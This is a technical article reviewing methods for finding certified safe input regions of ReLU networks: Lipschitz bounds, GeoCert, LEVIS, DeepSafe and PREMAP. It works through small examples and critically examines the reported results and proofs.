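For the small network at (1, 1), f(c) = 1. In the ℓ∞ norm L = 2, since raising both inputs by r raises the output by at most 2r. The Lipschitz radius is therefore ½, which equals ρ. At (1.4, 0.2), f(c) = 0.6, so the Lipschitz radius is 0.3, but the nearest violations start at (1, 0), 0.4 away. The Lipschitz radius is too small here because the output falls at the full rate L only while both inputs are positive, and x₂ stops affecting the output once it drops below zero.

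Real networks add a second source of error because the best L is usually unknown. Jordan and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so a common substitute is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. For g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), this product is 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, although the slope of g never exceeds 1. The product adds the slopes of the two ReLUs instead of subtracting one from the other. These overestimates multiply from layer to layer, which shrinks the safe radius.

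An overestimate of L still gives a sound radius, but an underestimate gives one that is too large. For this reason *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, separates certified radii from estimates such as the CLEVER score, which is fast to compute but doesn't guarantee that the ball is safe.

### Searching outward through the linear pieces

GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, finds ρ by exploring the polytopes on which the network is linear. It starts in the one that contains c and works outwards:

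1. Measure the distance from c to each face of the current polytope and put the faces in a queue, nearest first.
2. Take the nearest face from the queue. If it lies on the boundary of the safe region, stop, because its distance is ρ.
3. Otherwise cross the face into the polytope on the other side and go back to step 1.

Crossing a face normally changes the state of exactly one ReLU. The search always takes the nearest face first, so by the time it reaches a violation, it has explored everything closer to c.

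GeoCert would start from (1.4, 0.2) in the upper-right quadrant, using the ℓ∞ norm. The nearest face is on the line x₂ = 0, at a distance of 0.2, and the next is the face on x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the violations start, at 0.4. The search crosses x₂ = 0 into the lower-right quadrant, where f(x) = x₁ − 1, and finds another stretch of boundary there, also at 0.4. The next face in the queue is a boundary face, so ρ = 0.4.

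This works well only because the polytopes on which a ReLU network is linear always meet face to face, as Jordan and colleagues prove. They show that when polytopes overlap arbitrarily, the number of flat parts in the boundary of their union can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they meet face to face, the boundary has no more flat parts than the polytopes have faces. The number of polytopes can still be enormous, and the search has to visit every one that the final ball touches.

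GeoCert can also use a Lipschitz bound to visit fewer of them. It ranks each face by the smallest value of ‖y − c‖ + f(y)/L over the points y on that face, so faces where the output is still well above zero move back in the queue. The search also starts with a larger proved radius, which at (1.4, 0.2) is 0.3 instead of 0.2. This radius can only grow, so a user who runs out of time still has a safe ball.

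Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two very small networks, using 128 MNIST images of ones and sevens. They compared it with a mixed-integer program and with Fast-Lip, a Lipschitz-style lower bound. The figures are averages.

| ReLUs | Norm | Fast-Lip bound | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | ℓ∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | ℓ∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
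| 70 | ℓ₂ | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | ℓ₂ | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

GeoCert and the mixed-integer program are both exact, and they agree on every radius. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and reached between 71% and 83% of the true value. The mixed-integer program was faster than GeoCert in all four rows, though by less in the ℓ₂ norm. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes a similar pattern: methods that move from one linear piece to the next do better with ℓ₂ balls, while other branch-and-bound methods do better with ℓ∞ balls.

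In a second test, on a network with 60 ReLUs, neither exact method finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had proved larger ℓ₂ radii than the mixed-integer program on all five images shown, for example 2.251 against 2.0. But the mixed-integer program had only checked the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported 2.251 however fast it ran. The comparison would have been fairer if the mixed-integer program had used bisection between 2 and 4.

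These 2019 results are for networks with fewer than a hundred ReLUs. They are useful now mainly because they show how much computation an exact radius takes and because GeoCert can stop early with a valid answer.

### Replacing the yes-or-no variables

Chehade and colleagues start from the mixed-integer version of the nearest-violation problem. Its cost comes mainly from the yes-or-no variables. Another way to write a ReLU with argument z and output y is

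y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition forces either y = 0 or y = z, and together with the two inequalities it makes y equal to max(z, 0). Conditions that require at least one of two nonnegative quantities to be zero are called complementarity constraints. They need no yes-or-no variables, so a solver for continuous problems can handle them. Chehade and colleagues use them for most of the ReLUs and keep a reduced mixed-integer program for the rest.

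On MNIST, this combination took 1.34 seconds and the full mixed-integer program took 10.48 seconds, 7.8 times as long. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the times were 5.96 and 17.47 seconds, a ratio of 2.9. The abstract in the conference record of Chehade and colleagues gives a reduction of up to 17 times, which is larger than in either of these comparisons.

The networks are smaller than the paper's figure of 894 neurons suggests. The MNIST network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and 10 outputs, which add up to 894. Only the 100 hidden units are ReLUs, so the full program needs at most 100 binary variables. If the CIFAR-10 network takes whole images as input, the figure can't apply to it, since each image has 3,072 values.

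For the MNIST test, Chehade and colleagues centred the ball on the first image in the test set, a seven. The nearest violation was only 0.1 away in pixel magnitude. The altered image still looks like the same seven to a person, but the network classifies it as a three.

### A nine-bus power grid

The other test has only three inputs, which makes the radii easier to interpret. It uses the IEEE nine-bus system, a standard model of a small power grid with nine connection points. Three of these points draw power, with usual demands of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts (MW), and three others have generators. The network takes the three demands and predicts how much each generator should produce.

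Each prediction must stay within the generator's physical limits, which are 30 to 100 MW for the first and third generators and 60 to 200 MW for the second. These limits give six inequalities. To train and test the network, Chehade and colleagues varied the usual demands by up to 10%, solved a simplified power-flow problem for each of 1,000 samples, and used 800 of the solutions for training. The demands in the data therefore differ from the usual ones by at most 12.5, 9 and 10 MW.

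The centre was placed at the usual demands, and the distance from it to the nearest violation was compared with a Lipschitz bound computed from the product of the layers' norms. The last column below gives the greatest possible distance between a sample and the centre.

| Norm | Lipschitz bound | Nearest violation | Farthest possible sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.52 MW | 16.24 MW | 12.5 MW |
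| ℓ₂ | 12.88 MW | 28.12 MW | 18.4 MW |
| ℓ₁ | 4.80 MW | 47.28 MW | 31.5 MW |

In all three norms, the ball out to the nearest violation contains every demand pattern that the network could have seen in training, with some room to spare, whereas none of the Lipschitz balls contains them all. An operator with only the Lipschitz bound would have to treat much of the network's normal working range as unproven. With the larger ℓ∞ ball, all three demands can be wrong by 16 MW at once and the predictions still stay within the generators' limits, though they may not be good predictions.

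However, the Lipschitz bounds are weaker than they need to be. An ℓ₁ ball fits inside the ℓ₂ ball of the same radius, so the ℓ₂ bound of 12.88 proves an ℓ₁ radius of 12.88, far more than the 4.80 in the table. The same ℓ₂ ball contains a cube with an ℓ∞ radius of 12.88/√3, or 7.4. An earlier version of the paper gave Lipschitz bounds that were larger by a factor of √2 in every norm, apparently because a constant in the formula changed. Neither correction extends the Lipschitz balls to the edge of the training range, but the advantage of solving the exact problem is smaller than the ratio of almost ten in the last row.

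For the larger balls, the reported ℓ₂ radius of 28.12 is almost exactly the maximum that the ℓ∞ radius of 16.24 allows. In three dimensions an ℓ₂ radius can be at most √3 times the ℓ∞ radius at the same centre, and √3 × 16.24 is 28.13. The ℓ₂ radius can only be this large if the nearest violation in the ℓ∞ norm is close to a corner of the cube, where all three demands have changed by about 16 MW. The threat to this network is therefore a change in all three demands together, and a much larger change in one alone may be harmless.

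### How exact is the radius?

The paper's title describes verifiable spaces as "exact", but whether a ball is exact depends on how the solver found it. A violation at distance d from the centre proves that ρ is at most d, but there may be another violation closer in. Showing that the ball of radius d is safe requires a proof that ρ is at least d.

Jordan and colleagues found that GeoCert's nearest violations were on average 31.6% closer than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known search for small changes that fool a classifier. A ball drawn out to the attack's violation would therefore have a radius about 46% too large and would contain violations.

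A mixed-integer solver bounds ρ from above and below. The upper bound is the distance to the closest violation found so far, and the lower bound is a distance below which the solver has ruled out every violation. When the bounds agree to within the solver's tolerance, the solver has proved the radius. If time runs out first, the lower bound is still a safe radius. Chehade and colleagues had already published the nine-bus radii in the earlier version of their paper, which solved the full mixed-integer program, so those radii don't depend on the faster method.

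The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. It replaces the binary variables with complementarity constraints. The solver then searches the resulting nonconvex problem iteratively and stops at a point that satisfies a local optimality condition. No small move from that point leads to a closer violation, but there may be a closer one elsewhere.

A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Let

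h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x|, and require h(x) ≥ 0. The safe inputs run from −1 to 1. From the centre 0.2, the nearest violations lie just beyond 1, so ρ = 0.8. But a search that starts on the left will stop at −1, at a distance of 1.2. From there, a small step to the right leads to safe inputs and a small step to the left leads farther from the centre, so the optimality condition holds. The ball of radius 1.2 nevertheless runs from −1 to 1.4, and everything between 1 and 1.4 is a violation.

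Chehade and colleagues also report a gap of 0.004 between the faster method's solution and the optimum. This is good evidence that the solver did not stop at a poor local solution in the cases they measured, but it doesn't guarantee the same for a new input. Measuring the gap there would require solving the full mixed-integer program, which the method is meant to avoid. Any error is also in the unsafe direction, because a suboptimal solution lies too far from the input and makes the ball too large. Even a small gap can leave a thin outer shell that contains violations. The abstract in the conference record is worded more cautiously than the title and describes the faster method as "approximating the verifiable region in a principled way".

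A fixed-region check can supply the missing proof. The fast solver proposes a radius, and a verifier checks a slightly smaller ball around the same centre. In the example, the verifier would reject a ball of radius 1.19 and might return a violation at 1.1. A new search from 1.1 would move inward to 1, giving a radius of 0.8, and a check at 0.79 would succeed. This last check can be slow because verifiers most often run out of time at radii close to ρ. Checking 0.7 instead covers a smaller ball, but the lowest output rises from 0.01 to 0.1, which leaves the verifier much more room for error.

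## Moving the centre and combining many balls

An exact radius has limited use if the centre is badly placed. In the small network, the largest safe ℓ∞ ball around (1, 1) has radius 0.5, although there is safe space above it and to its right. Moving the centre to (1.25, 1.25) raises the radius to 0.75, and the ball becomes [0.5, 2]². No larger square fits inside the L-shaped preimage. The area grows from 1 to 2.25 and the coverage from 13% to 30%.

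The new square contains all of the old one, but it doesn't make the input (1, 1) any safer. An input x inside a ball can change by r − ‖x − c‖ in any direction before it might leave the ball. For (1, 1) this is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same tolerance as before. Moving the centre helps to describe many safe inputs at once, but is of little use to someone who only cares about errors around one expected input.

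Chehade and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing centres. LEVIS-α looks for a single large ball, and LEVIS-β collects many balls of different sizes.

### LEVIS-α: averaging violations into a new centre

LEVIS-α starts from a safe input c and repeats the following steps, where d is the number of inputs:

1. Find the nearest violation to c. Its distance is the current radius.
2. Go from c in exactly the opposite direction and find the first violation there.
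3. Choose a direction at right angles and find the first violation each way along it. Continue until there are d pairs of opposite violations.
4. Average all 2d violations and make the result the new centre.
5. Stop if the radius has changed by less than a set tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 solve the nearest-violation problem again with one extra constraint, x = c + kv, where v is the chosen direction and k is positive. The averaging works because a violation close to c on one side and a distant one on the other have a midpoint farther from the close one. (The published listing gives some of the angles differently, but only this reading produces the opposite pairs that the explanation relies on.)

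We can follow the algorithm on the small network, counting everything outside the domain as a violation. From (1, 1), the nearest violation is at (0.5, 0.5) and the opposite one is at (2, 2). The perpendicular line through (1, 1) leaves the domain at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The centre moves to the average of these four points, (1.125, 1.125), where the radius is 0.625. The next two moves give radii of 0.6875 and 0.719. Each move halves the remaining distance to (1.25, 1.25), so here LEVIS-α approaches the best square.

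Each move requires solving 2d optimisation problems, where d is the number of inputs. The nine-bus power network has three inputs and needs six problems per move, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels and needs 1,568. One move for an MNIST image would take 35 minutes if each problem took 1.34 seconds, the time the fast solver needed for an ordinary nearest-violation problem, although problems restricted to a line should be easier. Chehade and colleagues recommend LEVIS-α for small, bounded safe regions and report results for it only on the nine-bus network.

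### Testing the convergence theorem

According to a theorem in the paper's main text, the balls LEVIS-α finds in any bounded safe region converge to one that touches the region's boundary in at least two points almost opposite each other across the centre. The appendix proves this only for regions that are also convex. Chehade and colleagues acknowledge after the proof that the result can fail for non-convex regions. If a narrow passage joins two convex parts, the centre can move back and forth between them forever. They conjecture that this is rare, and observe that in practice the search tends to get "caught" in a small convex part.

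Getting caught ends the oscillation but can leave a small ball. Suppose LEVIS-α starts at (1.4, −1), in the right arm of the small network's preimage. The nearest violation is to the left, at (1, −1), and the opposite one is on the domain's edge at (2, −1). The vertical line through the start is safe from −2 to 2. The average of these two points and the line's two ends is (1.45, −0.5), and later moves approach (1.5, 0), where the radius is 0.5. This ball touches the boundary on its left and right sides, as the theorem guarantees. Its area is 1, less than half that of the square in the corner, so a ball that touches the boundary at two points isn't necessarily the largest.

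If a round ball inside a convex region touches the boundary at two exactly opposite points, no larger ball fits in the region. The boundary is tangent to the ball at each of these points, so the whole region lies between two parallel walls one diameter apart. The theorem fails even for a triangle, though it would be a strong result for convex regions if it held. A disc inside a triangle can't touch two sides at opposite ends of a diameter, because those sides would have to be parallel.

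An equilateral triangle whose largest disc has radius 1 shows what LEVIS-α does instead. If the search starts at the middle of the triangle, it already has the best possible centre. The nearest side is 1 away and the corner opposite it is 2 away. The two violations at right angles to that line are equally far away, so they cancel out. The average of the four violations therefore lies (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 closer to the corner, and moving the centre there reduces the radius to 0.875. Further moves take the centre around a cycle of three positions, and the radius settles at 15/17, or about 0.88. The stopping rule is then satisfied, but the disc touches only one side.

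The proof claims, without deriving it, that each move makes the distances on opposite sides of the centre more equal until the difference disappears. This step fails for the triangle, where the difference never disappears.

None of this makes the final ball unsafe, as long as the radius was computed for the final centre. However, the printed algorithm returns the newest centre with the radius from the previous one. After the first move in the triangle, that would pair a radius of 1 with a centre where only 0.875 is safe. Solving the nearest-violation problem once more at the final centre removes the risk. The algorithm could also easily store the largest ball found so far, so that a bad move would waste time but not make the returned ball smaller.

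### The large ball on the nine-bus network

On the nine-bus network, Chehade and colleagues compared the LEVIS-α radius with two baselines, the exact radius at the usual demands and the Lipschitz bound. Averaged over five random runs, the LEVIS-α radius levelled off at 3 to 9 times the baseline radii. The comparison with the exact radius is more informative because only the centre differs.

They take the levelling off of the radius as a sign that the ball touches two edges of the safe region. In the triangle, however, the radius levels off when the ball touches only one edge, so a flat curve is weak evidence that it touches two.

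A radius three times the exact ℓ∞ value of 16.24 MW would be about 49 MW. The generator limits allow a total output between 120 and 400 MW, a range of 280 MW. Inside a cube with a radius of 49 MW, the total of the three demands varies by about 292 MW, so the cube must contain some demands that the generators can't meet. The network still predicts outputs within the limits for those demands, which is enough to satisfy the requirement, but the predictions can't be correct. A larger ball is therefore not always more useful. This one would also extend well beyond the demands used in training, which stayed within 12.5 MW of the usual values.

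### LEVIS-β: collecting balls along a path

A single ball can't describe an L-shape well, however good its centre is. LEVIS-β keeps every ball it finds and uses each one to choose the next centre. The user supplies a starting input, lower and upper limits for each input, an angle for the search direction and a smallest acceptable radius ε. The starting input, shifted by a small step, becomes the first entry in a queue of centres. The algorithm then works as follows:

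1. Take a centre c from the queue and find its radius r.
2. If r is at least ε, save the ball. Then find the first violation b̂ from c in the chosen direction.
3. Mark the point m on the way to b̂, at 0.99 of the radius. This "surface point" is just inside the ball.
4. If m is outside the input limits, stop.
5. While m lies in a saved ball and is more than ε from b̂, move it halfway towards b̂. Put the result in the queue.
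6. If r was below ε, skip steps 2 to 5. Draw random points between c and one of the input limits until one is safe, and put that in the queue.

Each new centre is safe because b̂ is the first violation in its direction, so every point between c and b̂ meets the requirement. The surface point lies on this segment, and so does the new centre, which is halfway from the surface point to b̂. This argument depends on aiming at b̂ in both steps. The printed formula for m instead uses the overall nearest violation, which may lie in another direction, so the segment from m to b̂ could cross a violation. Even that mistake would not produce an unsafe ball, since an exact solver would return a radius of zero for an unsafe centre and the algorithm would discard it.

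For example, in the small network, the line from (1, 1) towards (2, 0) leaves the domain at (2, 0). The surface point in this direction is (1.495, 0.505). It lies inside the first square, so the algorithm moves it halfway to (2, 0), to about (1.75, 0.25). The square around this new centre has radius 0.25 because the right edge of the domain is 0.25 away. Together, the two squares cover 17% of the preimage, while the best single square covers 30%.

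The second square is small because of the rule for placing centres. The new centre is at best halfway between the old ball's surface and b̂, and the new ball can't reach past b̂, so its radius is at most about half the gap the old ball left in that direction. A square with radius 0.5 would have fitted in the right arm, but its centre is not on the line the algorithm searched.

The random restart in step 6 handles preimages in separate pieces. For the one-input network |x| − 1, a search that starts at 1.5 moves only through safe inputs, so it cannot cross the violations between −1 and 1. A random draw from the whole interval below the current centre can land below −1. How well this works depends on how much of the sampled range is safe. With three inputs, a piece that fills a tenth of each input's range takes up a thousandth of the volume, so hitting it would take about a thousand draws on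 average. With 784 inputs, random draws would practically never find such a piece.

The queue never holds more than one centre, because each pass removes one and adds at most one. A run follows a single path through the preimage and ends when a surface point falls outside the input limits. This can happen early or late, regardless of how much of the preimage the balls cover. Chehade and colleagues therefore suggest many parallel runs with different angles, starting shifts and random seeds.

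### Fifty-two balls and no coverage figure

On the nine-bus network, LEVIS-β found 52 balls. Chehade and colleagues summarise their radii, which are in megawatts:

| Statistic | Radius |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.10 |
| Lower quartile | 0.16 |
| Median | 0.42 |
| Upper quartile | 2.46 |
| Mean | 3.75 |
| Largest | 23.58 |

Half of the balls allow each demand to differ from the centre by no more than 0.42 MW, while typical demands are around 100 MW. The few large balls account for nearly all the volume. In an earlier version of the paper, the first three balls were relatively large and the radii dropped from the fourth on. The small balls mostly lie far from the starting point and, according to Chehade and colleagues, close to the edge of the safe region.

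On MNIST, most balls had radii below 0.07, which Chehade and colleagues attribute to the larger number of inputs and the more complex network. These radii come from the fast solver, so they may be slightly too large. Changing the search angle, the starting shift and the random seed produced balls in different places. A two-dimensional map of the centres showed four clusters, one for each of four search angles. Chehade and colleagues interpret this as a hint of regular structure in the safe region, but searching in four directions would probably produce four clusters in many kinds of region, so the map mainly shows where the algorithm looked.

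Chehade and colleagues claim in their conference-record abstract that LEVIS-β "systematically captures the entirety of the verifiable space". Their paper gives the number of balls, their radii and their distances from the starting point, but no coverage figure for either network. It leaves improving coverage by searching in several directions to future work. Their general-audience summary more modestly describes many smaller bubbles that "cover more space".

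A finite number of ℓ∞ balls usually can't cover the whole preimage. The small network's preimage has a slanted edge between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and any finite set of axis-aligned squares inside the preimage leaves small triangles uncovered along that edge.

The paper's results also suggest that the gap on the nine-bus network is large. If LEVIS-α really found an ℓ∞ ball with a radius of about 49 MW on the same network, the 52 balls of LEVIS-β can't fill even that one cube, because their combined volume is less than two-thirds of the cube's even if none of them overlap. The sum of their cubed radii is at most the largest radius times the sum of the squared radii, which is about 73,000, while the cube's cubed radius is about 115,000. The two results may come from separately trained networks, in which case the comparison doesn't apply.

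With only three inputs, coverage would have been easy to estimate by drawing random demands, running the network to see which are safe, and counting how many of the safe ones fall inside a saved ball. Coverage can also be part of the task. Marzari and colleagues describe a version of the preimage problem in which the user sets the share of the estimated volume that the inner approximation must reach. LEVIS-β has no such target, so when it stops, the user can't tell whether the balls describe the safe inputs well.

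### Letting the data choose the balls

LEVIS starts from one known input and uses the network's violations to guide its search. The earlier *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used labelled data to help place balls and used a verifier only at the end. It is designed for classifiers and begins with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k groups around k averages, with k set to the number of labels. It then keeps dividing any group that contains more than one label until every group has a single label.

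Each group then defines a ball centred on the average of its points, with a radius equal to their average distance from that centre. Gopinath and colleagues use the average distance rather than the largest, which would include all the points, because the outer parts of a group often contain little data and may belong to another class. They rank the groups by density, the number of points divided by the radius, and send the densest to Reluplex, an early exact verifier for ReLU networks. Reluplex checks each wrong label separately, so a ball can be safe against some mistakes and not others. This is useful when one mistake is much worse than another. For example, it may be tolerable for a traffic-light classifier to read green as yellow, but not red as green.

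They tested the method on one of the ACAS Xu networks, with about 2.7 million labelled inputs. The clustering gave 7,100 groups with more than one point, and they checked the 40 densest for up to 12 hours each.

| Result | Balls |
|---|---|
| Safe against every wrong label | 18 |
| Safe against some labels, timed out on the others | 9 |
| Timed out on every label | 3 |
| Contained a violation | 6 |

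These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't account for the other four. The developers of the network considered some violations unrealistic because the inputs had combinations of heading and speed that nearby correctly classified inputs didn't share. When the search held those values fixed, two of the six balls no longer contained a violation. The developers accepted the violations in the rest as genuine but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

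The MNIST results were much worse, and none of the ten densest balls was fully safe. In eight of them, Reluplex found, for each of the nine wrong digits, an input that scored higher for that digit than for the right one. The other two were safe only against the least likely digit.

The ACAS Xu proofs also cover only part of each region called "safe". The clustering measured distance in the ℓ₂ norm, but Reluplex couldn't represent an ℓ₂ ball, so Gopinath and colleagues checked the ℓ₁ ball of the same radius. Any violation found in the ℓ₁ ball is also a violation in the ℓ₂ ball, but with five inputs the ℓ₁ ball has only about 5% of the ℓ₂ ball's volume. They acknowledge that a proof applies only to the ℓ₁ ball.

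DeepSafe fixes each ball's radius from the data before checking it, so a failed check yields no safe ball. LEVIS would shrink the ball to the nearest violation and keep it. The two methods could be combined by taking centres from DeepSafe's clusters and radii from LEVIS's nearest-violation problem. For the six ACAS Xu balls with violations, this would have given smaller safe balls wherever the centre was safe.

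But the fixed radius lets DeepSafe assume that every input in a dense group's ball truly has the group's label, so a proof would mean that the network is right throughout the ball. A nearest-violation radius shows only that the network's answer stays the same. The answer may stay the same well past the point where the correct answer changes, and then a larger ball contains more mistakes. Gopinath and colleagues point out that DeepSafe's assumption can also fail if the data don't represent the region well. The difference between the two radii matters less for the power network, because the generator limits are the same for every demand.

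### Using a collection of balls while a system runs

Two of the DeepSafe researchers extended the method in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), which reports 177 proved regions for ACAS Xu. Of these, 125 are safe against every wrong label and 52 against particular wrong labels. One of the regions is an ℓ₁ ball of radius 0.28, in rescaled inputs, in which the network always outputs the label for no conflict with another aircraft.

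They use such regions as contracts between the parts of a larger system. Their example is an automatic braking system in which a neural network recognises traffic lights. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the vehicle stops within three seconds if the network reports a red light. The contract for the network is that any image inside one of the proved balls gets the same label as the ball's centre. If both hold, the vehicle will stop for every red-light image in a ball whose centre the network correctly labels red, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network and the vehicle together.

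The proof doesn't apply to images outside the balls, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a guard that checks each input while the system runs and switches to a fail-safe action when the input is in none of them. The check takes little compute, but the guard might trigger the fail-safe action too often, because it does so for every safe input that the balls miss. A car that brakes for most of its camera images is not usable. The braking example is only an illustration and includes no proved balls for a real camera network. The MNIST results suggest that such balls would be hard to find even for small images of digits.

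## The case for other shapes: polytopes, boxes and sampled regions

Such a guard would trigger less often if its regions filled more of the preimage, and other shapes can fill more of it than balls. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, the best square covers 30% of the preimage and the rectangle along the right edge covers 53%. Adding the rectangle's mirror image along the top edge brings coverage to 93%. Polytopes can cover even more because their sides can follow the preimage's slanted edge.

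### From a linear bound to a polytope

Zhang and colleagues' tool, PREMAP, builds its polytopes from the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. On a given region, bound propagation produces a linear lower bound a·x + b ≤ f(x). The part of the region where a·x + b ≥ 0 is therefore an inner approximation of the set where f(x) ≥ 0, and it is a polytope if the region is a box. If the requirement has several inequalities, each one adds a linear constraint of this kind.

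Fixed-region verification needs only the minimum of this function over the region. PREMAP keeps the whole function.

On the domain [−2, 2]², both ReLUs of the small network are unstable, so each needs a linear lower bound αx with a chosen slope α. With α = 1 for both, the bound is x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ f(x), so every input with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is safe. These inputs form a triangle with an area of 4.5, or 60% of the preimage. With α = 0 for both, the bound is −1 ≤ f(x), which does not prove any input safe.

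For verification, α = 0 is still the better choice, because its bound gives the true minimum over the square, −1, while the bound with α = 1 falls as low as −5. The best slopes for a worst-case check can therefore be useless for describing a preimage. PREMAP chooses slopes that make the polytope large. It samples random points in the region and adjusts the slopes so that the polytope contains as many of them as possible. A plain count of these points changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues give each point a smooth score that rises as the point moves into the polytope. The sampling only guides the search, and the polytope is sound for any choice of slopes.

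### Splitting the region

One polytope rarely describes a preimage well, so PREMAP cuts the region in two, bounds each part separately and takes the union of the resulting polytopes. If we cut the small network's domain at x₁ = 0, the polytope for the left half is x₂ ≥ 1, which is exactly the safe part of that half. The right half still has one unstable ReLU, and its polytope covers an area of 4 out of the 5.5 that is safe. Together, the two polytopes cover 80% of the preimage. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0 makes both ReLUs stable, and the union of the three resulting polytopes equals the preimage.

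PREMAP always splits the part where it estimates, from random points, that the polytope misses the most safe volume. Zhang and colleagues prove that a split never reduces the total volume, leaving aside the randomness in the slope search. A user can stop at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

When a network has few inputs, PREMAP tries halving the range of each one and keeps the split that helps most. For images, it splits on the ReLU that divides the random points most evenly. If that ReLU is in the first layer, a plane separates the inputs that activate it from those that don't, so both parts are polytopes. Deeper in the network, the border is bent, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a plane. They write that any linear function between the ReLU's lower and upper bounds gives a valid plane.

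This keeps the pieces from overlapping, but it can put inputs on the wrong side, where PREMAP derived the bound for the opposite ReLU state. For example, take a single input x from −1 to 1, a second-layer ReLU with argument z = ReLU(x) − ¼, and the output 0.1 − ReLU(z). Where z ≤ 0, the output is 0.1, which is safe. Violations start just above x = 0.35. But cutting where the valid lower bound x/2 − ¼ on z equals zero puts every input up to x = 0.5 on the side treated as safe, including the violations above 0.35.

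*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* describes PREMAP's successor. Its pseudocode defines each part by the actual sign of the ReLU's input. This is sound, but the parts are no longer polytopes, and testing whether an input belongs to one requires running some of the network.

### Coverage and running time

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on small controllers and on a classifier of handwritten digits. For the digits, the input domain was an ℓ∞ ball around one image. The table gives the inner approximations. For each of the three controllers in the middle of the table, it shows the result for the widest input range.

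| Task | Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Pieces | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking lot | 2 | 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 11 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digit, radius 0.07 | 784 | 600 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
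| Digit, radius 0.09 | 784 | 600 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

The search stops when it reaches a target, 90% for the first two rows and 75% for the rest, so these figures don't show the most PREMAP could cover. The first two rows are averages over several properties or networks.

Matoba and Fleuret's exact method (2020) took 53 minutes and 13 polytopes on the parking task, and 106 minutes and 131 polytopes on collision avoidance. Giving up a tenth of the preimage made the computation hundreds or thousands of times faster. According to Zhang and colleagues, the exact method also could not handle networks as large as the three controllers.

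PREMAP's running time can also rise suddenly. When a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the centre of a digit could take any values, one polytope covered the whole preimage in under three seconds. With a 4 × 4 patch, coverage reached only 43% after 678 pieces and more than eight minutes.

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.04 around a digit, Zhang and colleagues report that the verifier α,β-CROWN had no result after 267 seconds, while in three seconds PREMAP found two polytopes that covered the entire ball "up to sampling error". But the verifier has to rule out every violation, including any in a corner of the ball. A polytope can miss that corner and still contain every sampled point, because a corner has almost no volume in 784 dimensions.

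Sampling error also affects claims about proportions. Zhang and colleagues used PREMAP to check that controllers choose the right action for at least 90% of the inputs in a region. Their algorithm compares an estimated volume with the threshold, and two of the three estimates were 90.0%. Each input in the polytopes is proven safe, but an estimate this close to the threshold doesn't prove that the polytopes fill 90% of the region.

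### The faster successor

PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP, chooses which ReLU to split mainly by how much accuracy the bound loses there. It also draws new random points when a piece has too few left, and skips the slow bounding step for pieces that appear to contain no safe inputs. Of these changes, the better choice of ReLU helped most.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* tests PREMAP and PREMAP2 on traffic-sign images with a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels that can take any colours. The goal was to cover 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. On a fully connected network with 900 ReLUs, PREMAP succeeded in 50% of cases and PREMAP2 in 85%. On a convolutional network whose first layer alone has 28,800 ReLUs, PREMAP succeeded in 36% and PREMAP2 in 70%.

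In the aircraft control task, PREMAP2 reached 47% coverage in ten minutes and PREMAP reached 0%, but both tools split on ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 75% for the same input range in about three minutes by splitting on inputs instead. PREMAP can therefore still be the better choice for networks with few inputs.

PREMAP2 also gives confidence intervals for its volume estimates and can weight some inputs more heavily than others, so it can be used to estimate proportions of a population. In one test, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* compares a network's predictions of high income for men and women. On average, the inner and outer approximations put the share of women predicted to earn a high income between 51.1% and 53.2%, and the share of men between 66.9% and 68.5%. A collection of balls with low coverage could not give bounds this tight.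 The paper concludes that the gap between men and women always exceeds its limit of 15 percentage points, but these averages guarantee a gap of only 13.7 points.

### Outer approximations with INVPROP

An upper bound on the output gives an outer approximation in the same way. On the small network's domain, each ReLU is at most (xᵢ + 2)/2, so f(x) ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. Every safe input therefore satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2. The unsafe input (0, 0), where f = −1, also satisfies this condition.

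Kotha and colleagues' INVPROP method produces tighter sets of this kind. It assumes that the output meets the requirement and uses this assumption to narrow the ranges of the network's ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues note that the computation needed to do this for every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

However tight such a set is, it can't certify inputs as safe, because like any outer approximation it may contain violations.

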